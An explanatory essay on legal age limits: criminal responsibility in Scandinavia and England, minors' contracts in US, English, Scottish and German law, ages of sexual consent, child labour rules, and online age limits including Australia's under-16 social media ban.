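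About two-thirds of the offences were against property, most often shoplifting, and the punishments were mild. In 2011, 71% of convictions at 14 ended in a fine and 2% in a prison sentence or similar sanction. Denmark therefore learned that the prospect of a fine and a criminal record does not stop 14-year-olds from stealing, but much less about whether locking up violent 14-year-olds would reduce violence.

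Younger Danish children could still face compulsion after the age of criminal responsibility returned to 15. Since 2019, Youth Crime Boards have dealt with children aged 10 to 14 whom police suspect of violence, and can order them into mandatory programmes lasting one or two years. Critics cited by Delmage and colleagues say these proceedings resemble a court's but sidestep its legal guarantees. Children too young to be prosecuted may therefore also lack the rights of a defendant.

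### Sweden goes down, and England considers going up

Sweden has now made a change like Denmark's, but for much graver crimes. On 13 August 2026 its parliament voted 281 to 66 to lower the age from 15 to 14 (CTV News, *Swedish parliament cuts age of criminal responsibility to 14*). The lower age applies only to especially serious offences such as murder, aggravated rape and aggravated weapons crimes (NRK, *SVT*, 2026). The change is temporary and took effect on 10 September, three days before a general election. The government had wanted 13 but could not find a majority. The Council on Legislation, which reviews bills before they reach parliament, had also advised against 13. In *Skärpta regler för unga lagöverträdare* (2026), it objected that the government had proposed related changes separately, so the bodies consulted could not judge the plan as a whole.

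*Historisk ændring* (Vallentin, 2026) quotes the justice minister, Gunnar Strömmer, as saying that the existing system failed to protect people from lethal violence, give victims redress or break the destructive patterns around these children. It also reports the critics' objection that 14-year-olds cannot understand the consequences of what they do. Strömmer's reasons would apply to a dangerous child of any age, while the critics' objection, if true, would count against convicting any 14-year-old, however dangerous.

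Swedish criminal networks are recruiting young teenagers to carry out attacks, as Noll (2026) reported in *Sweden mulls prison for young teens as violent crime rises*. The Danish results, which come mostly from property crimes such as shoplifting, don't show what will happen with children like these. Custody may prevent some attacks by keeping the attackers off the street. But if gangs choose 14-year-olds because courts can't punish them, they can switch to 13-year-olds. The exception for serious crimes has a precedent. Delmage and colleagues note that Sweden could punish children for serious crimes from 14 until 1902, when it made 15 the age for every offence.

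Elsewhere, politicians have reversed increases in the age of criminal responsibility or proposed lowering it. Australia's Northern Territory passed a law in 2022 raising the age from 10 to 12 and promised to consider raising it to 14 after two years. A new government returned it to 10 in October 2024. South Korea has considered lowering its age from 14 to 13. In Argentina, attempts to lower the age to 13 had failed, and it was still 16 at the end of 2023.

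In England and Wales, the pressure is to raise the age of criminal responsibility. A Bar Council report published in June 2026 recommends 14, mainly on the grounds that early prosecution makes children more likely to reoffend. It cites a Co-op Foundation survey of more than 3,000 people in which 65% thought the age should be above 10, as did 61% of victims of crime. That fits poorly with the view, shared by Delmage and colleagues, that public opinion stops governments from raising it. Perhaps opinion has softened, or ministers worry more about the next terrible case than about a survey. The government has promised to consider the report. It has also commissioned David Ormerod, a law professor, to review the youth courts by August 2027, but the Law Gazette reports that his review is not specifically examining the age.

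### The one-way ratchet

Todres thinks the law is systematically unfair to children. However responsibly an American child behaves, she cannot vote, sign a binding contract or drink, but if she commits a serious crime, lawmakers are quick to call her mature enough for adult punishment. In a 2009 newspaper article he called this a "discouraging one-way ratchet". As an example, he points out that every American state sets an age below which a child cannot consent to sex, but that when he was writing in 2012, more than forty states would still charge such a child with prostitution, even if a pimp kept all the money.

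Much of the pattern has a more innocent explanation. Knowing that it is wrong to stab someone is easier than judging a loan, a party's tax policy or the risks of an operation. A ten-year-old has heard the rule against hurting people all her life, and she can follow it without knowing what she will want at 30. Criminal law also requires only a fairly low standard of conduct, which is why it doesn't excuse adults with poor judgement. Anyone who agrees with Hamilton that each ability should have its own age should expect criminal responsibility to come early, and ages of 10 for murder and 18 for voting could both be right.

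The evidence on this ability is thin and mixed. *Peer assumption* describes a 2022 survey of 3,208 Chinese students, from junior high school to the first year of university. Empathy grew with age, but the ability to recognise what one is doing did not. That could mean that children have the ability before their teens, or that the questionnaire measured it badly. The survey did not include ten-year-olds. The Bar Council cites research by Unnithan and Arthur suggesting that many children who appear in court lack a basic understanding of right and wrong. Many of these children have suffered abuse, malnutrition or brain injury, as Delmage and colleagues point out, so what most ten-year-olds know may be a poor guide to what a ten-year-old defendant knows.

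The reply doesn't explain Todres's prostitution example, in which the law judges the same choice in two opposite ways. It also leaves out self-control. The Bar Council argues that teenagers who offend often know the rule and break it under stress, on impulse or in front of friends, and how quickly impulse control develops is a separate question from when children learn right from wrong. The reply also fits English law badly, because since 1998 prosecutors have not had to show even that a ten-year-old knew right from wrong.

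Prosecution demands much more of a child than knowing that an act was wrong. A defendant has to follow the evidence, instruct a lawyer and decide how to plead. An 11-year-old boy who cannot bind himself to a phone contract can plead guilty to burglary, a decision that may affect his schooling and job prospects in ways he can hardly foresee. In 2016 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended screening all defendants under 14 for developmental immaturity, but the government has not taken this up.

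## The view that age limits protect the young person: contracts, sexual consent and work

An 11-year-old, unlike an adult, cannot bind himself to a phone contract, so a phone company cannot sue him for two years of payments. Lawyers call his position an incapacity. Anyone who thinks age limits exist to protect young people will see it mainly as a restraint on the company, though it is also natural to read it as a judgement on his intelligence.

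Silbaugh (2020) sets out this view in full in *More Than the Vote*. She points out that whenever people argue about what a teenager can handle, the law is also restraining someone else, such as an employer, a shop, a nicotine company or an army recruiter, because the teenager is a minor. American parents, for example, can block military recruiters from contacting a child until she turns 18. These restraints do not depend on how much the child understands, so Silbaugh can accept that 16-year-olds are probably competent to vote and still want the age of majority to stay at 18.

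Her argument also raises a problem for Hamilton's view that young people should gain each right when they have the competence it requires. Researchers who find that teenagers make good decisions are studying teenagers whom the law already protects. A 16-year-old may seem sensible with money partly because lenders leave her alone, knowing they could not make her repay. If they could, they would advertise to her, and she would have to resist pressure that the researchers did not observe.

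Adults fall for manipulation too, as Silbaugh concedes, so people who hold this view need to explain why protection should stop at 18. The best reason is probably that protection also restricts people, and the restrictions do more harm as they get older. A 14-year-old loses little by being unable to sign a lease, because her parents have to house her, but a 30-year-old who couldn't sign one might have nowhere to live.

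Lawmakers protect young people by letting minors cancel contracts, punishing the older partner in a sexual relationship with someone below the age of consent, and forbidding employers to hire children for certain jobs.

### Cancelling the purchase of a truck

In April 1987 Joseph Dodson, aged 16, paid $4,900 in cash for a used pick-up truck in Columbia, Tennessee. He had borrowed the money from his girlfriend's grandmother. The dealers, Burns and Mary Shrader, did not ask his age, and Burns Shrader took him for 18 or 19. In December a mechanic told Dodson that the engine probably had a burnt valve. He kept driving, and a month later the engine blew up. He parked the truck in his parents' front yard and asked for all his money back.

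Dodson could ask for a refund because his contract was voidable, which meant he could cancel it without any complaint about the price or quality. The Shraders refused, Dodson sued, and while he waited for a trial, a hit-and-run driver struck the parked truck. By then it was worth $500. The judge reluctantly ordered the Shraders to take it back and refund the $4,900, which would have left them $4,400 worse off.

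American courts disagree about how much a minor should get back, as the Supreme Court of Tennessee explained in *Dodson by Dodson v. Shrader* (1992). Most states followed the traditional rule, under which the minor returns whatever he still has and recovers the full price. Some deducted the value of his use of the item, and others deducted its fall in value while he had it. The table applies each rule to Dodson's truck. The $150 a month for nine months' use and the $900 value just before the hit-and-run are only illustrative.

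**What Dodson would get back, after returning the truck**

| Rule | Deduction from $4,900 | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional rule | Nothing | $4,900 |
| Deduct the value of use | 9 × $150 = $1,350 | $3,550 |
| Deduct the fall in value | $4,900 − $900 = $4,000 | $900 |

The last row leaves out the hit-and-run damage because Dodson had already offered to return the truck, so a court might make the Shraders bear that loss. If the court charged him for that loss too, he would get $500.

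Tennessee's court decided that a seller who dealt fairly with a minor, without cheating or pressuring him, could deduct reasonable compensation from the refund for use, depreciation and any negligent or deliberate damage. It sent the case back for a trial on the details, including whether it was gross negligence to keep driving after the mechanic's warning. The court thought that young people do a great deal of business before 18 and that merchants should be able to deal with them safely. It also worried that full refunds would teach "habits of trickery and dishonesty". This reasoning is similar to Zimring's idea of a learner's permit, since a buyer who never bears a loss learns little from a bad purchase.

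Wisconsin's Supreme Court kept the traditional rule in *Halbman v. Lemke* (1980). James Halbman, a minor, agreed to buy a 1968 Oldsmobile for $1,250 from Michael Lemke, his manager at a petrol station. He had paid $1,100 when a connecting rod broke, about five weeks after the sale. Halbman never paid the $637.40 repair bill, so the garage took the engine and transmission, and vandals ruined what was left. Lemke still had to refund the $1,100. The court reasoned that charging Halbman for the damage would bind him to part of a deal he had a right to escape. The outcome would have been different if he had lied about his age or wrecked the car on purpose.

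Silbaugh gives two reasons for letting minors cancel contracts: to protect them from their own imprudence and from adults who would exploit their inexperience. Tennessee's rule protects them from exploitation but largely leaves them exposed to their own imprudence. Wisconsin's protects them from both, at the expense of sellers like Lemke, who had offered to help fit a replacement engine if Halbman could find one. But Wisconsin's rule is much easier for a teenager to use. In Tennessee he has to argue about fairness, depreciation and negligence before he knows whether he will get $900 or $4,900, and his lawyer may cost more than the difference.

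The right to cancel also expires. If Dodson's engine had kept working and he had driven the truck for a year after turning 18, a court would probably have found that he had ratified the contract, or accepted it as an adult, and could no longer cancel it. Courts used to sort minors' contracts into harmful ones, which were void, and beneficial ones, which were binding. Tennessee's judges abandoned this sorting and let the buyer decide for himself when he comes of age. The protection therefore ultimately depends on competence, because the law trusts the buyer at 18 to judge the contract he signed at 16.

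### Eleven waistcoats

A minor who could cancel any contract might find it hard to buy food on credit, so the law makes an exception for necessaries. The leading English case is *Nash v. Inman* (1908). A Savile Row tailor heard that a first-year Cambridge student was spending freely and sent a salesman to his lodgings. The student, who was under 21 and so still a minor, ran up a bill of more than £145 for clothes, including eleven fancy waistcoats. When the tailor sued, the student's father, an architect, testified that his son had arrived at Cambridge with plenty of suitable clothes.

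The Court of Appeal ruled against the tailor. It held that a seller must prove both that the goods suited the minor's condition in life and that the minor needed them when he bought them. Waistcoats might have suited a gentleman's son, but nobody could show that this one needed more. The tailor's barrister complained that a shopkeeper cannot know what clothes a customer already owns. That is true, and it gives shopkeepers a good reason to ask the father before offering a son credit.

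Even a seller who proves both points recovers only a reasonable price, whatever the minor agreed to pay. Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton explained that the duty to pay hardly comes from the contract. The law imposes it because the minor has received something he needed. On this account, the minor still cannot bind himself by a promise, so necessaries are not an exception to his incapacity.

The condition-in-life test ties the rule to social class. *Infants' Contracts*, Austen-Baker and Hunter's history of the English cases, describes an 1840 decision that made another Cambridge student, the son of a wealthy member of Parliament, pay about £8 for rings, pins and a watch-chain. One judge remarked that necessary clothing could include things without which the buyer would "lose caste in society". In an 1837 case, a horse counted as a necessary because a doctor had prescribed riding. A court today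 could well treat a basic phone as a necessary, though perhaps not the newest model.

Austen-Baker and Hunter also point out that English minors could always buy things for cash, so the disputes that reached court were mostly over credit. English law therefore protects a minor mainly when a seller sues for payment. It has given less help than American law to a minor like Dodson, who had already paid and wanted a refund.

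### Scotland and Germany

In Scotland, young people can get out of a contract only if the deal was a bad one, not whenever they choose. Under the UK Parliament's *Age of Legal Capacity (Scotland) Act 1991*, anyone aged 16 or over can make a binding contract, but a person who made one at 16 or 17 can, until turning 21, ask a court to set it aside if it was prejudicial. A contract is prejudicial if a reasonably prudent adult in the same circumstances would not have agreed to it and it has caused or is likely to cause substantial harm. Courts cannot set aside contracts that the young person made in the course of business, obtained by lying about their age, or ratified after 18 while knowing that they could challenge them.

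Dodson would probably have lost in Scotland. He paid what seems to have been a fair price for a truck that ran for months, and a prudent adult might have done the same. The Scottish rule protects young people from foolish bargains but not from ordinary bad luck. If a seller is worried about a later challenge, both sides can ask a judge to approve the deal in advance, after which nobody can challenge it under the Act. That would be a lot of trouble for a phone contract, but it might be worth it for a lease or the sale of inherited land.

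In Scotland, children under 16 can make only the kinds of contract that people of their age and circumstances commonly make, and only on terms that are not unreasonable. Any other contract is void. This rule lets an eight-year-old buy sweets and a 14-year-old buy a cinema ticket without the law having to list permitted purchases.

Germany relies on parents instead. Under the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*), children under seven cannot make contracts at all. From seven to 17, a child can accept something that brings only a legal advantage, such as a gift, but otherwise needs a parent's consent before the deal or approval after it. An adult who did not know the customer was a minor can back out until the parents approve, a right the Shraders did not have.

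The code also has a rule that Germans call the pocket-money paragraph. A child's contract is valid without her parents' specific consent if she has paid in full with money that they gave her, or let someone else give her, for that purpose or to spend freely. European Consumer Centre Germany's *Contracts with minors* gives the example of a child who has paid €50 of an €80 price and therefore has no valid contract yet. She also cannot take out a phone subscription, because it would commit her to payments from money she does not have. The rule limits a child's possible loss to what she already holds. Parents can still forbid particular purchases, and a court will not assume that they approve of a violent computer game.

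The three systems let different people decide whether a young person's contract stands. In most of the United States the young buyer decides afterwards, in Scotland a judge decides for 16- and 17-year-olds, and in Germany the parents decide. The systems also treat lies about age differently. A Scottish 17-year-old who deceives a seller about her age cannot have the contract set aside, while a German minor's false claim to be an adult does not affect whether the contract is valid.

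### When sellers would rather not deal with minors

Landlords and lenders, like car dealers, have a reason to turn minors away. A landlord who cannot enforce a lease will look for another tenant, and a lender who cannot collect will ask for a parent's signature. Tennessee's judges had this in mind when they called the old rule "intolerably burdensome for everyone concerned". Legislatures have responded by making some minors' contracts binding, usually where adults would otherwise refuse to deal with them.

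A film studio, for example, would be foolish to spend millions on a picture whose 12-year-old star could cancel the contract halfway through. In California a court can approve a minor's entertainment contract, after which the minor can no longer cancel it on the ground of age. In exchange, state law requires employers to put 15% of the child's gross earnings into a trust. Legislators introduced the trust after the child actor Jackie Coogan grew up to find that his mother and stepfather had spent most of his fortune. Illinois extended the idea in 2024 by requiring parents who earn money from online videos of their children to set some of it aside. These laws protect children from their own parents, so requiring parental consent, as Germany does, would not be enough.

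Student loans come with less supervision, since no judge reviews whether the loan suits the borrower. Under federal law, she cannot avoid repaying a federally guaranteed student loan on the ground that she was 17 when she signed. Congress sets the terms, which gives her some protection against predatory lenders but does not protect her from borrowing too much for a course she will not finish.

Online companies have a harder problem, because they sell to millions of customers they never see. GamesIndustry.biz's *Fortnite court decisions show risks of contracting with minors* warns game companies that a legal model that assumes an adult user does not fit a significant part of their market. A single purchase often involves little money, and companies usually most want to save the arbitration clause, which sends a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court and often rules out a class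 action.

American courts have disagreed about whether minors can escape arbitration clauses. Wilson Sonsini's *Court Refuses Video Game Company's Arbitration Bid in Minor-Involved Case* describes a California appeal court's refusal to send a young player's claims against Electronic Arts over in-game currency to arbitration. He had cancelled the entire user agreement, including the arbitration clause. But according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025), another player failed because his letter cancelled "all contracts". The court read that as a challenge to the terms as a whole, and the terms left such challenges to an arbitrator. The court considered it important that the Electronic Arts player had instead cancelled "any" contract. It is odd that a protection for inexperienced people should depend on such small differences in wording.

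A young person who cancels an agreement with a game company can revive it by continuing to play. Daily Journal's *Fortnite addiction keeps teen's claims out of arbitration* reports that a Los Angeles judge refused to apply that principle to a teenager who had kept playing Fortnite, because his alleged addiction had impaired his ability to stop voluntarily. That reasoning fits the protective view, since it stops a company from profiting from the weakness that the law guards against. But stopping can also weaken a claim. Public Citizen's *Dismissal of Roblox Minor Refund Class Action Affirmed* reports that a federal appeal court dismissed a claim over refunds for children's purchases on Roblox, a gaming platform, partly because the plaintiff no longer played and so could not seek an order changing the company's conduct.

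Companies have had more success by going through the parents. In a 2026 case against the streaming company Roku, a court found that children who had watched programmes through their guardians' accounts were bound by an arbitration agreement the guardians had accepted, according to the National Law Review. In *Garcia v. Roblox*, a screen for redeeming a gift card had stated that the user and her parent were agreeing to the arbitration clause (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2026). Vedder Price's *Recent Decision Provides Roadmap to Compel Arbitration of Claims Asserted by Minors* recommends the ruling to companies that want to hold minors to such terms. In a suit against a private school, however, a New York judge released two pupils from the arbitration clauses in their enrolment contracts and held only their mother to them, as Spiro and Harwood (2025) explain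 in *Allowing Minors to Repudiate Their Agreements to Arbitrate*.

The rulings that bind children to arbitration through their parents are hard to reconcile with an older line of cases. Silbaugh notes that most states that have considered the question do not let parents sign away a child's right to sue a ski slope or a skate park for negligence. She asks who gains from enforcing such a waiver, and the answer is the operator. Arbitration differs from a waiver because it moves a claim to another forum instead of destroying it, but a claim worth 99 cents is unlikely to be pursued there if nobody can join it to a million others. Separate age limits govern whether a child can agree to a company's use of her data.

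### Sexual consent

Contract law lets an adult make a deal with a minor and take the risk, but an adult who has sex with a minor below the age of consent can be guilty of a crime. In England, an adult who has sex with a 15-year-old commits an offence, even if the 15-year-old was willing, unless the adult reasonably believed that the other person was at least 16. If the child is under 13, a reasonable mistake about age is no defence.

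Age-of-consent law does not treat the child it protects as an offender. In 1894 an English court quashed Jane Tyrrell's conviction for helping and encouraging a man to have sex with her while she was under 16. The judges said Parliament had passed the law to protect girls like her, so it could not have meant to punish them under it. "Age of sexual consent" is therefore a poor name for a rule that mainly restricts what other people may do.

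Exceptions for partners of similar age show most clearly that age limits protect the young person. In Canada the age of consent is 16, but a 14- or 15-year-old can consent to sex with someone less than five years older, and a 12- or 13-year-old with someone less than two years older. A 15-year-old understands sex equally well whether her partner is 17 or 40. The law treats the two cases differently because a 40-year-old has money, experience and authority that he can use to get his way. The view that age limits track competence cannot easily explain the difference, unless it counts the ability to resist a particular person as part of competence.

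The same reasoning can justify a higher age of consent in some relationships. In England, a teacher who has sex with a 17-year-old pupil at their school commits an offence, though a stranger of the teacher's age would not. Parliament extended the rule to sports coaches and religious leaders in 2022. The law makes exceptions for married couples and for lawful sexual relationships that began before the adult took up the position. Canada sets the age at 18 where the older person is in a position of trust or authority, or where the relationship is exploitative.

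Japan's age of consent was 13 from 1907 until 2023. Local ordinances punished many adults who had sex with older minors, but with much lighter penalties. For a victim of 13 or over, prosecutors in a rape case generally had to prove violence, intimidation or an inability to resist. Several acquittals in 2019 set off monthly protests, and campaigners argued that a child who is frightened of a teacher or relative may freeze. A 2023 law raised the age to 16 and redefined rape around the absence of consent. If the younger person is 13 to 15, the age limit applies only when the older person is at least five years older.

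Japan's justice ministry justified the country's age-of-consent rules by saying that consent takes two abilities. The first is understanding that an act is sexual, which it said children of 13 generally can do. The second is working out how the act will affect oneself and dealing with the other person accordingly. The ministry said that children of 13 to 15 do not have enough of this second ability when the partner is much older. This reasoning combines competence with protection, since how much ability a child needs depends on who the other person is.

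Other countries have changed their laws for similar reasons. South Korea raised the age of consent for sex with adults from 13 to 16 in 2020, after police exposed chat groups in which men had blackmailed women and girls into making sexual videos. In 2021 France made it rape for an adult to have sex with a child under 15 who is at least five years younger, whether or not force is proved. It did so partly because prosecutors in one case had at first charged a 28-year-old with a lesser offence for sex with an 11-year-old, as they saw no evidence of coercion. Reformers in all of these countries objected to what adults had got away with, and did not need to show that children had become less mature.

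Age-of-consent laws can also criminalise the young people they are meant to protect. In England, two 15-year-olds who have sex with each other both commit an offence, though official guidance discourages prosecuting teenagers of similar age for consensual sex. California has no close-in-age exception, so a 17-year-old who has sex with another 17-year-old is guilty of a misdemeanour. In 2008 the House of Lords upheld the rape conviction of a boy who had been 15 when he had sex with a 12-year-old girl. Prosecutors had accepted that she was willing and had told him she was 15. A rule aimed at older exploiters is hard to defend when applied to a child who was deceived about the other child's age.

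### Work

Employment law also places the duty on the adult. If a factory hires a 13-year-old, inspectors fine the factory, and the child owes nothing. This rule is stricter than the contract rule, which let Dodson keep his truck if he wanted to, because the child cannot waive it to keep the job.

English judges once judged young workers' contracts case by case, asking whether each was on the whole good for the minor. Austen-Baker and Hunter describe two girls of 12 and 14 whose mother bound them to a London dancing master for seven years in 1886. He had to teach them, but he did not have to find them work or pay them unless they performed for him, and they could not take other work without his permission. When they danced for the showman P. T. Barnum, the master sued him and lost because the court found the apprenticeships too one-sided to be valid. In an 1894 case, the judges upheld a railway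 boy's agreement to give up his right to sue for injuries because in exchange he joined an insurance scheme that paid out regardless of fault.

This test works only for children who reach a court, and most working children never did. Most countries now rely on minimum ages instead. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, adopted the main treaty, Convention 138, in 1973, and more than 170 countries have ratified it. The United States has not, though its federal rules for work outside farming have a similar structure.

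**Minimum ages by type of work**

| Type of work | ILO Convention 138 | US federal law, most jobs | US federal law, farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light or part-time work | 13 (12 in some developing countries) | 14, with limits on hours | 12 with a parent's consent, outside school hours |
| Ordinary work | 15, or the end of compulsory schooling if later (14 in some developing countries) | 16 | 16 in school hours, 14 outside them |
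| Hazardous work | 18 (16 with training and full safeguards) | 18 | 16 |

Light work under the convention must not harm a child's health or schooling. A country can also issue individual permits for younger children to act or perform. The age tiers depend more on the harm each kind of work may do than on the skill it needs. Many 14-year-olds could learn to use a meat slicer, for example, but American law bars them from using one at work until they are 18.

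American 14- and 15-year-olds may work at most three hours on a school day and 18 hours in a school week, and for most of the year they must stop by 7 p.m. The federal limits on hours end at 16. Federal law then bars 16- and 17-year-olds only from certain dangerous jobs, which Silbaugh reports include roofing, excavation and work in meat-packing plants. As of January 2020, 26 states had their own limits on night work or total hours for those ages.

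The US farm rules are hard to justify as protection for children. Agriculture is one of the more dangerous industries, yet a 16-year-old can do farm work that federal law classes as hazardous, and children of any age can do any job on a farm their parents own or operate. Congress wrote these exceptions for a country with many family farms, but they also let a 12-year-old pick vegetables on a stranger's farm with her parents' consent.

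Several states have recently loosened their rules. In 2023 Arkansas dropped its state permit for workers under 16, which had required proof of age and a parent's signature. That year Iowa let 14- and 15-year-olds work until 9 p.m. during the school year, and let 16- and 17-year-olds serve alcohol in restaurants with a parent's permission. In 2024 Florida let parents waive its 30-hour weekly limit for 16- and 17-year-olds in term time. A Florida bill to allow overnight shifts at those ages failed in 2025.

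Supporters of these changes say that parents know better than state officials what their children can manage. They also argue that jobs teach responsibility, that families need the money, and that employers are short of staff. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, presented the permit as a burden on parents that did little for children. Most of these claims have some merit. A 15-year-old who works in an ice-cream shop until nine in the evening is probably safe, and she may learn more there than at home.

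Opponents answer that the children at greatest risk work in places far more dangerous than ice-cream shops. In February 2023 the US Labor Department announced that Packers Sanitation Services, a cleaning contractor, had paid $1.5 million in penalties for employing at least 102 children aged 13 to 17 to clean saws and other machinery overnight at meat-processing plants in eight states. Many of the children in cases like this are recent migrants, some of whom live apart from their parents and owe money to the people who brought them. A parent's judgement does not protect a child who has no parent nearby. Forged documents can easily get around a permit requirement, but it at least makes somebody look at proof of age before the child starts work.

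Federal law also limits the effect of looser state rules. Most employers must follow whichever rule is stricter, so an Iowa restaurant covered by federal law still has to send a 14-year-old home at 7 p.m. on most school nights. The Labor Department told Iowa this in 2023. An employer who reads only the looser state law may break the federal one without knowing it.

### Protection that hides control

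Todres supports child labour laws but says they also limit children's rights. Some critics doubt that protection is the real purpose of age limits. In 1966 a Church of England board told the Latey Committee that setting the age of majority at 21 served the interests and convenience of people other than the young. Parents, employers and landowners have had reasons to keep young people dependent. The committee's report led Parliament to lower the age to 18.

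Austen-Baker and Hunter wrote their history largely to answer this charge. They note that the board offered no evidence, and that two centuries of judgments on minors' contracts consistently favoured the minor. They were struck that juries, which often included local tradesmen, tended to find that a young man's jewellery or coats were necessaries, while judges tried to keep the tailors from collecting payment. They also mention an act of 1874 that made loans to minors void, after moneylenders had sent circulars to boys at boarding schools. They argue that control can be meant to protect, as when a parent grips a toddler's hand beside a road.

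That argument is persuasive about contracts, but the same article contains a counterexample. Under the Poor Law, parish officers could force poor children into apprenticeships, which in the earlier period lasted until age 24 for boys. A child who served 40 days in another parish became that parish's responsibility, so to save local taxpayers money, officers often paid masters elsewhere to take children.

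Good intentions do not prove that a rule protects people. English judges and lawyers long said that barring married women from making their own contracts protected them, but the rule left husbands in charge of their wives' property. A better test is who can use the incapacity and who can waive it. A wife could not end her husband's control when it stopped suiting her. An American minor can keep a good bargain and cancel a bad one, so the rule on voidable contracts passes easily. The German rule puts parents in charge, which is safe only as long as they act in the child's interest. Work rules that nobody can waive give parents and employers no power over the child, but they can still leave a 15-year-old without a job that she needs.

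## New age limits for online services

Lawmakers have been setting age limits for online services for less than thirty years, so their reasons are mostly documented. Some rules set the age at which a young person can agree to a company's use of her personal data. Others set the age for holding a social media account, and a few recent ones cover particular products, such as chatbots that play a boyfriend or girlfriend. All of them make companies responsible for complying, as child labour rules do, but they give parents very different powers.

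**Online age limits, December 2026**

| Rule | Age | Who must comply | Can a parent waive it? | How companies check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US children's privacy law | 13 | Sites and apps that are aimed at children or know a user is a child | Yes | Usually by asking for a date of birth |
| EU data protection regulation, Article 8 | 16, or as low as 13 where a country chooses | Companies that rely on the user's consent | Yes | Usually by asking for a date of birth |
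| Australian social media law | 16 | Large social media platforms | No | Face scans, documents, or clues in the user's activity |
| UK rule on romantic chatbots (planned) | 18 | Companies that offer them | Apparently not | Not yet settled |

### How 13 became the internet's age

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires the sites it covers to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The sites must also make a reasonable effort to check that the consent came from the parent, for example through a signed form or a card payment.

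The original Senate bill would also have covered older teenagers, requiring websites to tell the teenagers' parents about data collection and let them stop it. Civil liberties groups objected that a 15-year-old looking for information about abuse or birth control might give up if the site had to contact her parents. Online businesses disliked the cost, and Congress dropped the older group. Edward Markey, who had pressed for the law in the House, said two decades later that he had thought 13 was too young but that it was the best he could get.

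Congress decided how long parents should keep a veto, but it never found that 13-year-olds understand what companies do with their data. The argument for ending the veto early was much the same as the argument for letting minors see a doctor in confidence.

Thirteen became the minimum age for social media as a side effect of the American act. Parental consent is expensive to collect, so most platforms banned younger children in their terms of use instead. *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* (Fraser and Griffiths, 2024), a briefing for the Australian Parliament, notes that the platforms also applied this limit in Australia, where no law required it, and that children could easily get round it. Under the American act, a general-interest site has duties only if it knows that a user is under 13, which gives the company a reason not to find out. Dods Political Intelligence's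 *Social Media Ban for Under-16s* cites research by Ofcom, the British regulator, in which 82% of children aged 10 to 12 used social media. The House of Commons Library's *Proposals to ban social media for children* gives a figure of 37% for children aged 3 to 5.

The European Commission took the age of 13 from the American act when it proposed a new data protection regulation in 2012. Governments raised the age to 16 late in the negotiations and then, after protests, let each country choose any age from 13 to 16. Germany and Ireland kept 16, France chose 15, Austria 14 and Sweden 13. These differences are unlikely to reflect how well children in each country understand advertising technology.

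Article 8 of the regulation applies only when a company relies on the user's consent to use their data. The regulation also allows other grounds, such as needing the data to perform a contract. A parent can consent for a child below the national age, and the company must make reasonable efforts to verify this. The preamble says that counselling services offered directly to children should not need a parent's agreement. Article 8 does not change contract law, so a 13-year-old in Sweden can validly consent to tracking by an app whose other terms may not bind her.

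### Australia chooses 16

Australia's law regulates accounts rather than data. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent anyone under 16 from having an account. Children and parents face no penalties, according to *Social media age restrictions*, a guide by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. A parent who thinks her 15-year-old is ready for Instagram cannot give permission for an account.

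Australia's Parliament passed the bill on 29 November 2024, eight days after the government introduced it. The government's fact sheet, *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, supports the age of 16 by referring to "a growing body of evidence" that young people are past the most vulnerable stage of adolescence by then, and it cites one study. In that study, Amy Orben and colleagues analysed surveys of about 17,400 young people in the UK and found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15.

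The fact sheet does not mention that the study found the same pattern at 19 for both sexes, or that less satisfied people also went on to use social media more. A law based strictly on these results would let girls join at 14 and boys at 16, or keep everyone off until 20. A limit of 16 for everyone is a defensible compromise rather than a finding of the study.

Other evidence before Parliament weighed against a ban. Fraser and Griffiths found little evidence that a blanket ban was the best response to online harm. A parliamentary committee that had just finished an inquiry into social media declined to recommend any minimum age. More than 140 researchers signed a letter calling a ban "too blunt an instrument". The eSafety Commissioner, who now enforces the law, had avoided endorsing a ban a few months earlier. She compared social media to swimming, which children learn with lessons and guardrails.

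The communications minister gave a different sort of reason in the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024 second reading speech* (2024). She wanted to establish that social media is not "the defining feature of growing up in Australia". A family that keeps a 13-year-old off Snapchat on its own may cut her off from her friends, and a rule for everybody spares parents that choice. This is probably the best argument for the law, and it has nothing to do with competence. It also does little to show what the age limit should be, since a common limit of 15 would help parents in the same way.

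Parliament restricted only accounts, so a 14-year-old can still watch public videos without logging in. The minister said that the harmful features, such as constant notifications, mostly come with an account. The government exempted messaging apps and online games, and at first planned to exempt YouTube. The fact sheet gives the example of a 15-year-old who would keep his YouTube account. The regulator now lists YouTube among the restricted platforms, so a 15-year-old would lose that account.

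### What the first year showed

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by March, according to eSafety's compliance report *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). The figures count accounts rather than children, and some accounts were dormant. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, counted more than 750,000 removals by the end of June. Its total had reached 1,536,000 by 6 December, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). The total doubled in five months, which suggests that Meta had missed many accounts or that children kept opening new ones.

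Surveys are a better guide. The regulator, eSafety, questioned 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 in early 2026. It is also following more than 4,000 children and families for two years with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, and in March it collected the study's first results since the ban.

**Australian children before and after the ban**

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account (survey of parents) | 49.7% | 31.3% |
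| Child has an account (two-year study) | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child uses a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child feels left out without social media | 43.3% | 36.3% |

In the two-year study, about a fifth of account holders had given up or lost their accounts, but only about one user in twenty had stopped using the platforms. The survey of parents shows a larger fall, possibly because some parents don't know what their children are doing. The two-year study found that parents had become less aware of their children's social media use, particularly when the children were girls or aged 10 to 12. The Commissioner warned in 2024 that children who use social media in secret may be less willing to ask an adult for help.

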